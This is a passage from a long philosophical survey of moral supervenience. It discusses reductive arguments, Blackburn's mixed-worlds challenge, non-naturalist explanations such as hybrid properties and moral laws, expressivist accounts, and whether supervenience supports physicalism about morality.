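Streumer could insist that these are not really moral theories, perhaps because a moral theory must apply to all possible acts alike. But then the definition of a moral theory would build in supervenience. Elson also denies that reduction is independent of which moral theory is correct. Given step 7, a theory that covers all possible worlds has implications for which properties are identical, while one that covers only the actual world does not. Whether reduction is true and which moral theory is correct seem to be separate questions because we usually have the second kind of theory in mind.

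### If what is possible varies from world to world

When Jackson collects *every possible* wrong act in step 1, he assumes that the same things are possible relative to every world. The standard modal logic, S5, guarantees this, since it implies that whatever is possible is necessarily possible. Schmitt and Schroeder investigate what happens if we give up S5. A world is then possible *relative to* another, and strong supervenience splits into two claims.

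- Absolute: matching acts have the same moral status in any two worlds that are both possible relative to ours.
- World-relative: matching acts have the same moral status if one is in a world that is possible relative to ours and the other is in a world that is possible relative to *that* world.

In S5 these are equivalent, but in weaker logics one can be true while the other is false. Suppose that nobody in our world tricks an owner into consenting, but somebody does in each of two worlds that are possible relative to ours. The act is wrong in one of these worlds, and an exactly matching act is not wrong in the other. Suppose also that neither world is possible relative to the other. The world-relative claim can still be true, because it involves no comparison between the two acts. But Jackson cannot complete his list, because the same profile has the verdict "wrong" in one world that is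 possible relative to ours and "not wrong" in another.

The world-relative claim still supports one-way connections. If somebody in our world took money without consent or need and acted wrongly, then necessarily anyone who matches them acts wrongly too. These connections give sufficient conditions for wrongness but not a complete list.

Ralph Wedgwood relies on this gap to accept supervenience without reduction. To do so, he must deny the absolute claim about natural properties. Some complete natural description could then fit an act that is wrong, and could also fit an act that is not wrong. Schmitt and Schroeder find this deeply implausible, and their objection does not simply presuppose S5, which they reject themselves. Wedgwood can reply that the absolute claim holds if the base also contains mental facts, which he regards as irreducible. Schmitt and Schroeder find it just as unintuitive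 to deny the claim for the natural base alone. Their objection is persuasive, because few people who share the intuition about the bank manager would want to add that a natural duplicate of the embezzlement is right in some other world that is possible relative to ours.

Giving up S5 also creates a problem for step 7. Schmitt and Schroeder credit Dunaway with a proof that someone who rejects S5, but keeps the principle that relative possibility between worlds is symmetric, cannot accept both of the following claims.

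- Properties are identical if and only if they are necessarily coextensive.
- Identical properties are necessarily identical.

Without S5, two properties can belong to the same things in every world that is possible relative to ours, but to different things in a world that is possible relative to one of those worlds and not to ours. By the first claim, the properties would then be identical from the standpoint of our world and distinct from the standpoint of another. Schmitt and Schroeder call it "mind-boggling" to deny the second claim, so they give up the first. A defender of Jackson could require that the properties belong to the same things in all worlds that are possible, possibly possible, and so on. But then the list in step 1 must cover all those worlds too.

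### Reduction by essence

Reduction does not have to be a matter of identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an alternative, based on Rosen's work, on which moral properties reduce to base properties if two conditions hold:

1. For each moral property, having some base property is both necessary and sufficient for having it.
2. This connection follows from what the moral property *is*.

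To be the number one, for instance, is to be the successor of zero. This reduces one to what it is "built out of", zero and the successor relation. One is also the only positive whole number equal to its own square. That too is true in every world, but it follows from what the number is and so doesn't give an account of it. The long disjunction D could likewise match wrongness in every world without being any part of an account of wrongness.

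Supervenience gives us the first condition if we allow the long list. To reach the second, we need another premise. Rosen's argument uses Fine's claim that every necessary truth holds because of the natures of things. Someone who accepts this theory of necessity can argue from supervenience to reduction without claiming that coextensive properties are always identical. Ralf Bader avoids that claim in another way, by arguing that the best explanation of supervenience is a form of grounding that makes moral properties identical to some of the base properties.

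Reduction implies supervenience on either account. If wrongness *is* some base property, two acts that differ in wrongness differ in that base property. The same follows if the nature of wrongness requires a certain base property and makes it sufficient. But supervenience does not imply reduction. Being wrong supervenes on not being wrong, because two acts cannot differ in one without differing in the other, but the two properties are opposites. The electrical conductivity of metals supervenes on their thermal conductivity, but only because of a law of nature that might have been otherwise. An argument from supervenience to reduction therefore needs metaphysical necessity, some freedom to build properties, and either step 7 or a theory that traces necessity to the natures of things. Non-naturalists can accept the first two and still have good reason to doubt both versions of the third.

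### A list that nobody could follow

Particularists hold that no set of principles can capture our moral obligations. Jonathan Dancy and Margaret Little, for instance, think a feature that counts against one act may count in favor of another. Step 5 might seem to refute them, since it gives exact conditions for an act to be wrong and holds necessarily.

But the statement may be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a gruesome entailment, an endless list of complete descriptions with no shorter equivalent. Little argues that a statement this specific explains nothing and is therefore not a principle. A bank clerk who asks why it was wrong to trick the owner learns nothing from being told that the act fits one of these descriptions, which also covers the position of every star. Dancy adds that people should be able to use a moral principle, and nobody could use an endless list.

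These replies protect particularism from supervenience, but they don't show that the list has no pattern. Jackson, Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that it must have one. Children learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. If right acts had nothing in common that we could recognise, we couldn't explain how they do this. Particularists can answer that right acts have their rightness in common, and that people can learn to recognise it without being able to describe it in other terms.

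If that answer is correct, it also makes Jackson's conclusion harder to accept. Wrongness would have a unity that the acts on his list lack when described only in base terms, which gives non-naturalists another reason to think that wrongness and the disjunction are two properties. But if a short descriptive rule determines which acts are on the list, like the rule in the bank's handbook, that rule is a much better candidate for what wrongness is than the list. Supervenience guarantees only the list, so we would have to do moral philosophy to find the rule.

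## Explaining why moral and non-moral facts vary together

Non-naturalists resist Jackson's argument by saying that wrongness and the long disjunction of base descriptions are two different properties. They then have to explain why no possible act has one without the other. Simon Blackburn raised a similar question in 1971, 1984 and 1985, but he asked about moral concepts and was arguing against realism in general. Later critics have mostly asked about the properties themselves and argued against non-naturalism alone.

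### Blackburn's missing worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs Blackburn's argument from two claims.

1. It is a conceptual truth that acts with the same natural properties have the same moral properties.
2. No natural description of an act conceptually entails a moral one. Utilitarians and Kantians who disagree about a fully described act need not be confused about the word "wrong".

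Suppose two people in the same world each break a promise, and their acts match in every natural respect. The meaning of "wrong" does not settle whether such acts are wrong (claim 2), but the two acts must either both be wrong or both not be wrong (claim 1).

| First promise-breaking | Second promise-breaking | Conceptually possible? |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | yes |
| not wrong | not wrong | yes |
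| wrong | not wrong | no |
| not wrong | wrong | no |

The last two rows describe what Blackburn called mixed worlds. With n matching acts, there are 2ⁿ ways to distribute wrongness, and only two are conceptually possible. For ten matching acts, the ban on mixed worlds excludes 1,022 of the 1,024 distributions.

Blackburn thought that realists could not explain this ban. If "wrong" picks out a property, and no natural description entails that an act has it, we would expect that one of the acts could have the property without the other. He compared the ban to a rule that allows two kinds of people to exist but never to travel to the same place.

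Sydney Shoemaker objected in 1987 that Blackburn was trying to explain a "non-fact". If strong supervenience is true, the first two rows are not both *metaphysically* possible, so there are not two kinds of possible world whose failure to mix needs explaining. According to *Blackburn's Supervenience Argument Against Moral Realism*, this objection affects only the later formulations. In 1971 Blackburn did not mention possible worlds. He argued that we can know by reflection alone that natural duplicates match morally, but cannot know in the same way that any particular natural description makes an act wrong. This contrast remains even if one of the first two rows is metaphysically impossible.

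Realists have replied in four ways. Some dispute claim 1, either because they doubt that supervenience is a conceptual truth or because they reject the natural base. To answer those who reject the natural base, Blackburn would need to find a base for which both of his claims are true. Others dispute claim 2. Jackson, for example, thinks we can analyse rightness in base terms, so a full enough description of an act would conceptually entail a verdict on whether it is right. He then has to answer Moore's "open question" argument of 1903. Moore argued that whatever natural property someone offers as the meaning of "good", a competent speaker can still sensibly ask whether things that have it are good. Philosophers disagree about how much that argument proves.

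A third group accepts both claims and declines to explain them. As Jonas Olson has noted, the claims are consistent, so anybody could introduce a concept that satisfied both, and perhaps we simply did. Blackburn can ask why we would want such a concept. His own answer appeals to what moral judgments are for, but the realist seems unable to explain why we have the concept.

The remaining reply is to accept both claims and explain them. James Dreier pointed out in 1992 that the pattern is unsurprising if it is a conceptual truth that moral properties are natural properties. Acts that share all their natural properties must then share their moral properties, and speakers can know this without knowing which natural properties the moral ones are. *Blackburn's Supervenience Argument Against Moral Realism* develops the idea with an invented name, "Julius", which refers to whoever in fact invented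 the zip. The inventor was Whitcomb L. Judson, but nobody could learn this just by understanding the name. Now suppose that Ada and Ben have exactly the same acquaintances.

- We can know by reflection that either both of them know Julius or neither does.
- We cannot tell by reflection, from a list of their acquaintances that includes "Whitcomb L. Judson", that they know Julius.

These two facts have the same form as Blackburn's two claims, and they are not puzzling, because Julius is one of the people who could be on the list. If "wrongness" similarly names whichever natural property fits a certain description, a naturalist can explain the ban on mixed worlds.

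Non-naturalists cannot use this explanation, because they deny that wrongness is a natural property. The non-naturalist Russ Shafer-Landau says that understanding a concept gives only limited insight into reality, so we may know that a connection exists without knowing its details. This is a fair reply to a puzzle about knowledge, but it leaves open why two properties that he considers different are connected.

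### Necessary connections between distinct things

Blackburn's argument cannot simply be restated in terms of metaphysical rather than conceptual possibility. Claim 2 would then be that no base description of a world metaphysically guarantees any moral fact, which everyone who accepts strong supervenience denies. Critics of non-naturalism therefore need a different principle, and many have used *Hume's dictum*, according to which there are no necessary connections between distinct things. If the dictum is true and wrongness is distinct from everything in the base, wrongness should be able to vary while the base stays the same.

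It is hard to say what "distinct" means. Being scarlet and being red are not the same property, yet nothing could be scarlet without being red. If we call them non-distinct just because they are necessarily connected, the dictum becomes true by definition and can't be used against any view. People usually accept the dictum because it seems obvious, but moral supervenience also seems obvious to most of them, so it is unclear why we should keep the dictum when the two conflict. Noah Gordon nonetheless defended its use against non-naturalists in 2023. A successful defence needs an account of distinctness that doesn't rely on necessity, and a reason to trust the dictum more than the claims it would overturn.

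McPherson replaces the dictum with a weaker principle, and argues as follows.

1. The moral supervenes on the base with metaphysical necessity.
2. Non-naturalists must treat this as a brute necessary connection between *discontinuous* properties, meaning properties that are not identical, do not reduce to one another and do not belong to the same general kind.
3. A commitment to brute connections of this sort counts significantly against a theory.

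Scarlet and red are no longer a problem, since both are colours and therefore continuous. The principle also leaves open that a theory with brute necessities might be the best one overall. It rests on the default assumption that, given two properties, something could have both, either one alone, or neither. Any exception requires an explanation. Scarlet and red have one, because to be red just is to be scarlet, crimson or some other such shade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that moral supervenience would be odd to accept without an explanation. One reason to believe it was Sidgwick's refusal to admit arbitrary variation in matters of right and wrong, and a necessity that holds for no reason seems at least as arbitrary.

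Victor Moberger thinks McPherson's argument misses Mackie's more basic challenge, which is to explain the "because" in "wrong because it is cruel". Mackie asked what this relation is and how we detect it. Explaining why wrongness never varies independently of the non-moral facts would not by itself explain how cruelty *makes* an act wrong. Mackie's questions also arise for Rosen, who denies that supervenience holds with full metaphysical necessity but presumably still thinks that cruel acts are wrong because they are cruel. However, these questions don't by themselves show that realists have no answers, whereas McPherson at least identifies a specific disadvantage of realism.

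Reductive realists have the easiest explanation, because reduction implies supervenience whether it works by identity or by essence. The connection with the non-moral base is then part of what wrongness is, so it needs no further explanation. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in 1992 that the reductionist must still explain why "good" refers to one natural property and not to another. That is a reasonable demand, but it concerns how words get their reference and would arise regardless of supervenience.

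### Hybrid properties

Non-naturalists often start by saying that certain non-moral properties *must* give rise to certain moral ones, as Shafer-Landau did in 2003. McPherson objects that this restates the necessary connection without explaining it.

Grounding looks more promising. Suppose some base condition N fully grounds the wrongness of the bank manager's act. Any duplicate of the act also meets N. If grounds necessitate what they ground, and N does not mention who the manager is, then N makes the duplicate wrong too. If every possible moral fact has grounds like this, supervenience follows. But this doesn't explain why N grounds wrongness and not, say, rightness. McPherson calls this "bruteness revenge" and compares it to pushing down a bump in a carpet only for it to come up somewhere else.

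Definitions can have the same problem. Suppose someone defines being a reason as having a distinctive justifying role, R, and being realised by base property B. It follows that reasons always occur with B. But the parts of an ordinary definition can occur separately. A bachelor is an adult, unmarried man, but there are married men and unmarried women. The non-naturalist, by contrast, has to say that nothing could have R while being realised by some other property, such as promoting suffering. This leaves a necessary connection between R and B unexplained, in place of the one between reasons and B.

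Stephanie Leary proposed a more ingenious solution in 2017, which *The Supervenience of the Normative and the Autonomy of Essence* (McPherson and Plunkett 2024) examines in detail. Leary begins with the idea that facts about essence, or what it is to be a certain thing, are *autonomous*, meaning that they are not the kind of fact that has a metaphysical explanation. Asking for one would be as misguided as asking what caused 2 + 2 to equal 4. By contrast, one can sensibly ask what caused the Big Bang, even though it may have had no cause.

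Leary then distinguishes pure moral properties from hybrid ones. The essence of a pure property, such as being good to some extent, specifies no base conditions sufficient for having it. The essence of a hybrid property, such as courage, has two parts.

- Meeting a certain base condition N, perhaps facing a danger for a certain kind of reason, is sufficient for being courageous.
- Being courageous is sufficient for being good to some extent.

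The base condition therefore guarantees courage, and courage guarantees some goodness. Both links follow from the essence of courage, so the essence of goodness need not include any base conditions, as non-naturalists want. Leary compares hybrid properties such as courage to double-sided tape because they connect base conditions to pure moral properties. If every possible instance of a pure moral property comes from some hybrid property, then the essences of the hybrids together explain supervenience, and it is a mistake to ask what explains those essences.

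David Faraci (2017) objected to the assumption that every instance of a moral property comes from a hybrid property. He asked why something couldn't be good without having any hybrid property. If this is impossible, the impossibility needs explaining as much as supervenience did. Leary had anticipated a similar worry and answered that, on the essence-based view, all necessities come from essences, including facts about which essences things lack. Faraci's question can then be answered in principle, but the answer depends on there being the right collection of essences.

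McPherson and Plunkett ask why we should believe in that collection of hybrids. It must include enough hybrids to cover every possible moral fact, but none that would attach the opposite verdict to the same base condition. They compare Leary's solution to occasionalism, the theory that mind and body are correlated because God continually intervenes. Unless we already have reason to believe in such a God, the theory does little to help someone who thinks that mind and body are separate.

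We also shouldn't accept a claim just because the fact it describes would need no explanation. McPherson and Plunkett imagine someone who explains why George hates broccoli by saying that hating broccoli is part of George's essence. If an infallible oracle told us this was true, we would have to stop asking why, but without the oracle we have no reason to believe it. They therefore revise McPherson's principle so that it counts significantly against a theory to posit an unexplained fact that prevents discontinuous properties from combining freely. The revised principle applies whether the fact lacks an explanation it ought to have or is of a kind that never has one.

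Standard examples of essence pass this test. Being a water molecule plausibly consists in being made of hydrogen and oxygen in a certain arrangement, and this shows how water fits into the rest of the physical world. By contrast, it would be absurd to make "2 + 2 = 4" part of the essence of being pink, although nothing pink could be a counterexample. McPherson and Plunkett think this is because colours and sums are so different in kind. According to non-naturalists, goodness and N are also very different in kind, yet courage is supposed to connect them. If we do find it natural to connect them, perhaps goodness is not so different from N, and the theory is closer to naturalism than its supporters wanted.

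Leary could point to courage as an independent example, since many people already believe that it has both a descriptive and an evaluative side. However, hybrids need a base condition that is sufficient for courage, and Roberts doubts that thick properties can ever be fully explained in purely non-normative terms. McPherson and Plunkett accept that Leary has shown how supervenience and non-naturalism can consistently both be true. That is an achievement, but a critic who says that non-naturalism has drawbacks can grant that it is consistent.

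### Moral laws

Another proposal adds general moral laws to the grounds of particular moral facts. Alice's being in pain does not by itself fully ground the badness of her state. It does so together with a law:

Alice is in pain + pain grounds badness → Alice's state is bad

Daniel Fogal and Olle Risberg defended a view of this kind in 2020, and Harjit Bhogal discussed explanations of supervenience by moral principles in 2024. The laws may be fundamental moral facts, which would make the view clearly non-naturalist. The view also fits how moral philosophers talk, since a utilitarian principle can be read as a law linking rightness to happiness.

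Like Schwarz's general principles, such laws explain strong supervenience only if every possible moral fact depends on them and they are metaphysically necessary. This raises the question of why a law joining two discontinuous properties could not have been otherwise. An essence-based explanation at least refers to the nature of the things it connects, while this one refers only to the law.

Defenders of moral laws can reasonably answer that some metaphysicians think grounding commonly or even always works through laws. If they are right, moral laws are not a special case. Shafer-Landau similarly argued that every explanation stops somewhere, and that nobody asks a physicist what makes the most fundamental laws of physics true. McPherson replies that philosophers usually take the laws of physics to be contingent, so they are not brute *metaphysical* necessities. He adds that we might be left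 with countless physical coincidences if there were no laws of nature, whereas a naturalist can explain the moral pattern without moral laws.

Mathematics is a better comparison, because the Platonist theory that numbers exist outside space and time probably does require brute necessities. Still, McPherson says the example would show only that a subject as successful as mathematics can justify accepting brute necessities, even though they count against a theory. Ridge also urges scepticism about defending non-naturalism by comparison with other subjects, since a strategy that explains supervenience in the philosophy of mind may not work in ethics.

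Matthew Kramer offers a moral explanation that needs no special metaphysics. When we try to imagine a second genocide that matches the first but is good, we may feel moral revulsion more than metaphysical puzzlement, and treating like cases alike is itself a moral requirement. This may well explain why people *believe* in supervenience, but McPherson thinks it cannot explain why moral properties are distributed as they are, if they exist in the robust sense non-naturalists intend. For a robust realist, an act's having the property of wrongness makes it true that the act is wrong, and Kramer's explanation reverses that order. Someone with a less robust view of moral properties could accept the reversal.

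### Truths about concepts

If supervenience is true by definition, it may need no further explanation. Philip Stratton-Lake and Brad Hooker argued along these lines in 2006, saying that it is part of the concept of a reason that something provides it. If you have a reason to go for a walk because the walk will be pleasant, your reason supervenes on the pleasantness, and there is nothing mysterious about that.

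McPherson answers with an invented word, "kats." If we could stipulate both that "kats" refers to cats and that all kats wear hats, without changing the meaning of any other word, we could prove that every cat wears a hat. We cannot stipulate both, because whether cats wear hats does not depend on how we define words. Likewise, defining a "reason" as something that never varies independently of the base guarantees at most that a property which did vary independently would not count as a reason. It does not explain why any property varies only when the base does.

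The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about hypothetical properties that are exactly like the moral ones except that they don't supervene. If only a definition excludes them from being moral, it is unclear why we should care so much about the moral properties and ignore these others. Even if a definition did guarantee supervenience, it might be like the testimony of an infallible oracle, which makes us certain that something is true without explaining why.

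Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau tried to meet this objection in 2014. They treat concepts as abstract, mind-independent objects whose essences make conceptual truths true. Some of these truths are substantial moral ones, for instance that it is wrong to slaughter people for recreation. In such cases, facts about concepts ground some of the facts about which acts have which moral properties. This addresses the oracle problem, because the conceptual truth is a "fact-maker" that helps to make the act wrong and doesn't just report that it is.

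This explanation covers too few cases. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau claim only that *some* moral truths are conceptual, which is already an unusual view, while supervenience applies to every possible act. The lie that comforts the widow is a hard case because the concept of wrongness does not seem to settle it. To explain why duplicates of that lie must have the same moral status, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would need to extend their account to all necessary moral truths, which would be much harder to defend.

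### Accepting the cost

David Enoch grants that it would be good to explain supervenience but denies that failing to do so matters very much when we compare whole theories. Nick Zangwill had gone further in 1997, suggesting that non-naturalists should accept supervenience as a brute necessity. Before him, Horgan and Timmons had suggested that only naturalists might have a reason to object to such a necessity.

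This position is consistent, but it has consequences outside ethics. As Rosen points out, it conflicts with the theory that all necessities come from the essences of things. Metaphysicians also usually treat a necessary connection as a sign of some deeper relationship. If supervenience is an exception, it would help to have a reason why ethics is different.

Nobody has a precise way to weigh these consequences. McPherson concedes this and says that the only convincing argument would go through metaphysics area by area, showing how many problems we could dissolve if positing brute necessities did not count against a theory. Väyrynen also puts the challenge comparatively, saying that a theory that cannot explain supervenience well is in that respect worse than its rivals. Someone who thinks, as Enoch does, that deliberation commits us to irreducible normative truths may reasonably accept non-naturalism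 despite this disadvantage. But they should then not object when defenders of a rival theory posit a brute necessity too.

### What expressivists can explain

Expressivists treat supervenience as a rule against making different moral judgments about cases we believe are alike in every non-moral respect. They explain this rule by what moral judgments are for.

- Hare thought that we use moral language largely to teach standards. A parent who praises a child for sharing one day and scolds the child for exactly the same thing the next has not given the child a pattern to follow.
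- Blackburn held that moral attitudes are meant to guide decisions, and that they could not do so if they varied between cases we believe to be the same.
- Gibbard compared moral judgments to plans and explained the rule by the requirement that plans be consistent. A plan to repay a loan in certain circumstances, combined with a plan not to repay it in exactly those circumstances, gives no guidance.

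Critics including Zangwill and Sturgeon accept that consistency is useful but doubt that its usefulness could make the rule a conceptual truth. The explanations also seem to cover too little, since a child needs consistent guidance only for situations that might actually come up, while supervenience extends to even the strangest possible worlds. Gibbard's critics ask why a planner has to be consistent about every conceivable situation, most of which nobody will ever face. *Expressivism, Constructivism, and the Supervenience of Moral Properties* (2012) makes a similar objection to expressivists who rely on our disapproval of inconsistent judgments, since that disapproval is an attitude people might not have had.

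Christine Tiefensee offers an explanation that seems better suited to the general rule. On her account, the function of moral words is to systematise steps from thought to action, such as "they are hurt, so I shall help them". This means marking the steps one regards as legitimate for everyone. Generality is therefore part of the function and does not have to follow from the convenience of being consistent.

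Dreier raised a different problem in 2015. Blackburn and Gibbard no longer deny that there are moral truths. They are *quasi-realists*, who begin with attitudes and plans but try to justify saying everything an ordinary realist says, including that wrongness is a property and that some acts really have it. They therefore seem committed to saying that no two acts can differ in wrongness without differing in the base. That claim is about properties, but their explanations were about judgments. By analogy, a newspaper might require its chess columnists to give the same assessment of identical positions. The requirement would explain why the columns were consistent, but not why identical positions give White the same chances.

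Quasi-realists can reply that a claim about moral properties is only another way of expressing a moral commitment, so once they have explained the commitment, nothing is left to explain. This is plausible if talk of moral properties involves nothing more than that. But the more they insist that their moral properties are like the realist's, the harder it is for them to avoid explaining why those properties vary with the non-moral ones. Dreier's objection thus removes much of the advantage that Blackburn claimed in 1971, at least for quasi-realists.

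Error theorists can easily explain supervenience only if moral properties are impossible, because then no two possible worlds differ morally. If moral properties merely happen not to exist in our world, error theorists still have to explain why moral properties would depend on non-moral ones in worlds where both exist. If supervenience is a conceptual truth, error theorists need the stronger claim that moral properties are conceptually impossible.

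### Does the necessity disappear or move?

To assess any proposed explanation of supervenience, follow it to the last fact it relies on, and ask two things about that fact.

1. Does it exclude a combination of properties that we would otherwise expect to be possible?
2. If so, does what those properties are make the exclusion intelligible, as it does for something scarlet that isn't red?

If the answer is yes to the first question and no to the second, the explanation has only replaced one unexplained necessity with another.

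A believer who says that acts are wrong because God forbids them could mean two things. They might mean that being wrong *is* being forbidden by God, in which case there is only one property, and nothing could be forbidden by God without being wrong. Or they might mean that God's forbidding an act gives it a further property, wrongness, which is of its own kind. We can then ask why God could not have forbidden the act without making it wrong. Answering that God's commands necessarily have that effect replaces one necessary connection with another.

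Moving the necessity into a moral law can still be worthwhile, because a single law could replace a separate necessary connection for every kind of wrong act, and it is better to have fewer brute necessities. A non-naturalist who offers such a law has simplified the theory but has not shown that it is free of brute necessity.

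## Arguing from supervenience to physicalism

Physicalists don't deny that there are promises, headaches or unjust laws. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, such things are either physical themselves or supervene on the physical. Someone who already accepts moral supervenience might therefore hope to reach physicalism about morality in a few steps:

1. Moral facts supervene on natural facts.
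2. Natural facts supervene on physical facts.
3. So moral facts supervene on physical facts.
4. Whatever supervenes on physical facts is nothing over and above them.
5. So moral facts are nothing over and above physical facts.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 because supervenience is transitive. But people who think consciousness is not physical reject step 2, and Moore's theory of goodness is the standard objection to step 4.

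### What physicalists need supervenience to say

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, began with the rough idea that physics, somewhat improved, is a correct and complete theory of the world. Physicalists have to say more than that nothing exists except the things physics recognises, because an opponent can agree that there are no spirits and still think that two physically identical people could differ in what their experience is like. Lewis therefore looked for a way to say that there is no difference of any kind without a physical difference.

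He first proposed that any two possible worlds that match physically match in every way. This is too strong, because most physicalists think their view is true of our world but could have been false. A world might match ours physically and also contain ghosts that never affect anything. Physicalists only have to say that ours isn't such a world.

Another proposed formulation of physicalism was that worlds with the same nonmental facts have the same mental facts. Lewis rejected it partly because it leaves open whether the nonmental facts are physical. Similarly, the supervenience of the moral on the non-moral does not imply physicalism, because it leaves open whether the non-moral facts are physical.

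Lewis also considered a version of supervenience that compares only worlds that obey our laws of nature. Dualists could accept this version, since they can believe in strict laws that connect each mental event with a physical one. Physicalism therefore needs supervenience to hold with metaphysical necessity. The restricted version is also too strong in one respect, because our laws might permit idle ghosts even if none exist.

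Three definitions avoid these problems.

- Lewis (1983): among worlds without alien natural properties, any two that match physically match completely. A property is alien if nothing in our world has it and one cannot build it from properties that things here have. By "natural" Lewis means properties that make for real similarity, such as having a certain charge, and the contrast is not with the supernatural.
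- Jackson (1998): any minimal physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate of it in every respect. To make a minimal physical duplicate, copy all the physical facts and stop there.
- Chalmers (1996): every positive fact about our world also holds in any world that matches it physically. A positive fact is roughly one that would survive any addition to the world. "There are cats" is positive, and "there are no ghosts" is not.

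All three allow that ghosts are possible. They also use strong global supervenience, because the weak form would allow Taylor Swift and Peter Singer to exchange mental lives in a world physically just like ours, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Physicalists compare worlds rather than individuals because what a person is thinking about can depend on their surroundings.

On Jackson's definition, physicalism about morality is the claim that every minimal physical duplicate of our world has the same moral facts as ours. In one respect this is weaker than the claim that the moral supervenes on the natural. If Klagge's disloyal spirits are possible, they refute the supervenience claim but not the physicalist claim, because no world with such spirits is a minimal physical duplicate of ours.

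Chalmers's definition suits morality less well. Suppose a god could make the bank manager's embezzlement right by commanding it. If we added that god to our world, the theft would no longer be wrong. Its wrongness would not survive every addition to our world, so the definition would not cover it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience Physicalism* discusses similar cases for the mind, in which a physical state guarantees pain unless a nonphysical "blocker" is present. Some philosophers think physicalism is false if blockers are possible, but Jackson's definition implies that it can still be true. For morality, Jackson's definition seems to give the right result. The wrongness of an act often depends on what is absent, such as consent, and the mere possibility of a god who would have made the act right doesn't make its actual wrongness nonphysical.

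### Zombies and the burning cat

The natural facts that matter morally include facts about experience. In Harman's example, children act wrongly when they set fire to a cat, and an obvious reason is that burning hurts it. If the pain supervenes on the cat's body and surroundings, then any moral fact that supervenes on the pain, body and surroundings together also supervenes on the body and surroundings alone. If the pain doesn't supervene on them, the argument fails at step 2.

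Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), argues that experience doesn't supervene on the physical with the necessity that physicalism requires. His best-known examples are zombies, which are physically exactly like conscious beings but have no experience at all. *Describing zombies* quotes his basic argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. There are conscious experiences in our world.
2. A world physically identical to ours, in which the positive facts about our consciousness don't hold, is logically possible.
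3. So facts about consciousness are further facts, over and above the physical ones.
4. So physicalism is false.

In a zombie world, the burning cat howls and struggles, and its nerves fire in the same pattern as in our world, but it feels nothing. If burning the cat is wrong only because of its pain, then it is wrong in our world and not in the zombie world. The two worlds differ in a natural fact, the pain, so this is no counterexample to the supervenience of the moral on the natural. But they don't differ physically, so the moral doesn't supervene on the physical.

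Someone could therefore accept the strongest form of moral supervenience, and even identify badness with pain, without being a physicalist about morality. Sturgeon's hedonist, for example, identifies goodness with a fundamental kind of pleasantness, and so reduces morality to something that isn't physical.

Some moral facts could supervene on the physical even if zombies are possible. If breaking one's word were wrong whether or not anyone had feelings, and zombies could give their word, then a zombie's broken promise would be wrong too. But the claim that breaking one's word is wrong regardless of feelings would need a separate moral argument, and that argument wouldn't show that the moral facts that depend on pain supervene on the physical.

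Tiehen (2018) notes in *Physicalism* that dualists of this kind still accept that experience supervenes on the physical as a matter of natural law. A chain of supervenience claims holds only in worlds where every link holds, so the strength of the conclusion depends on both links.

| Moral facts supervene on natural facts with | Natural facts supervene on physical facts with | Physical duplicates must match morally if they share |
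|---|---|---|
| metaphysical necessity | metaphysical necessity | nothing further |
| metaphysical necessity | natural-law necessity | our laws about mind and body |
| normative necessity | metaphysical necessity | our moral principles |
| normative necessity | natural-law necessity | both |

Only the first row gives physicalists what they need. (In every row, we leave out worlds with ghosts and other extras.)

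Chalmers's *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* describes a common pattern in arguments for dualism, which start with a gap between physical truths and what we can know about consciousness and infer a gap in reality. Many physicalists accept that we can conceive of zombies but deny that zombies are possible, much as someone who has forgotten plutonium's atomic number can conceive of its being 100. Moral supervenience doesn't help us decide whether these physicalists are right, which is a question about consciousness.

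### Why Moore's theory passes

If experience does supervene on the physical, the main obstacle to inferring physicalism is Moore's theory. Moore held that goodness is a simple, non-natural property, but that anything with certain natural features must be good. In 1984, Terence Horgan called excluding theories like Moore's an "acid-test" of any account of physicalism.

Suppose a basic moral principle, true in every possible world, makes it good to delight in a friend's success. Jackson's definition doesn't exclude such a principle.

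1. In our world, Rosa delights in a friend's success, and her delight is good.
2. A minimal physical duplicate of our world contains someone physically just like Rosa. If delight supervenes on the physical, this person feels the same delight.
3. The moral principle holds there too, so the delight is good.
4. The same reasoning applies to every other good thing. Nothing extra is good in the duplicate, because whatever features made it good would also belong to the matching thing in our world.
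5. So the two worlds have exactly the same distribution of goodness.

A minimal physical duplicate of our world contains whatever it must contain to match our world physically. If no world could contain Rosa's delight without its goodness, then the duplicate contains both, so copying only the physical facts does not leave Moore's goodness out. Lewis's definition gives the same result, because goodness exists in our world and is therefore not alien to it. Chalmers's definition does too, at least for goodness that no addition to the world could remove.

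Lewis could object that there are no such principles. He criticised David Armstrong's theory of natural laws for relying on necessary connections that Lewis found unintelligible. Lewis wrote that calling a relation "necessitation" no more gives it the power to necessitate than the name "Armstrong" gives a person mighty biceps. The same complaint would apply to Moore's principles. But even if Moore's theory is false, or could not have been true, it isn't a physicalist theory, and a definition of physicalism shouldn't classify it as one.

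Emergentism raises the same problem as Moore's theory. Emergentists traditionally held that minds have fundamental powers that physics leaves out. If the laws connecting minds with bodies are metaphysically necessary, as some philosophers think all laws are, then emergent minds also supervene on the physical. This makes it hard to dismiss Moore's theory as a peculiarity of ethics.

If basic moral principles are contingent, as Rosen thinks some are, then the test gives the opposite result, because copying the physical facts would not copy the principles. A minimal physical duplicate might have no moral principles, so that nothing in it was good or bad, or it might have different ones. A realist who thinks that irreducible moral facts depend on contingent principles must therefore give up physicalism about morality. Comparing only worlds that share our moral principles would not help, because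 that repeats Lewis's rejected proposal about the laws of nature. This realist could accept the new version without thinking that moral facts are physical, just as dualists could accept the earlier one.

### Horgan's extra condition

Horgan concluded in 1993 that physicalists need supervenience that they can explain in physically acceptable terms. William Lycan had coined the word "superdupervenience" for supervenience that has an explanation. In 2006 Horgan added to Jackson's definition the condition that there be no brute relations of metaphysical necessity between physical and nonphysical things or properties. Moore's theory violates this condition because nothing explains why goodness must accompany certain natural features.

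Polger (2013), in *Physicalism and Moorean Supervenience*, thinks Horgan misidentifies why Moore's theory conflicts with physicalism. The conflict arises because Moore takes goodness to be non-natural, and explaining how goodness is connected with natural facts would not remove it. Immaterial souls would likewise be a problem for physicalists whether a law of nature attached one to every brain or souls existed on their own.

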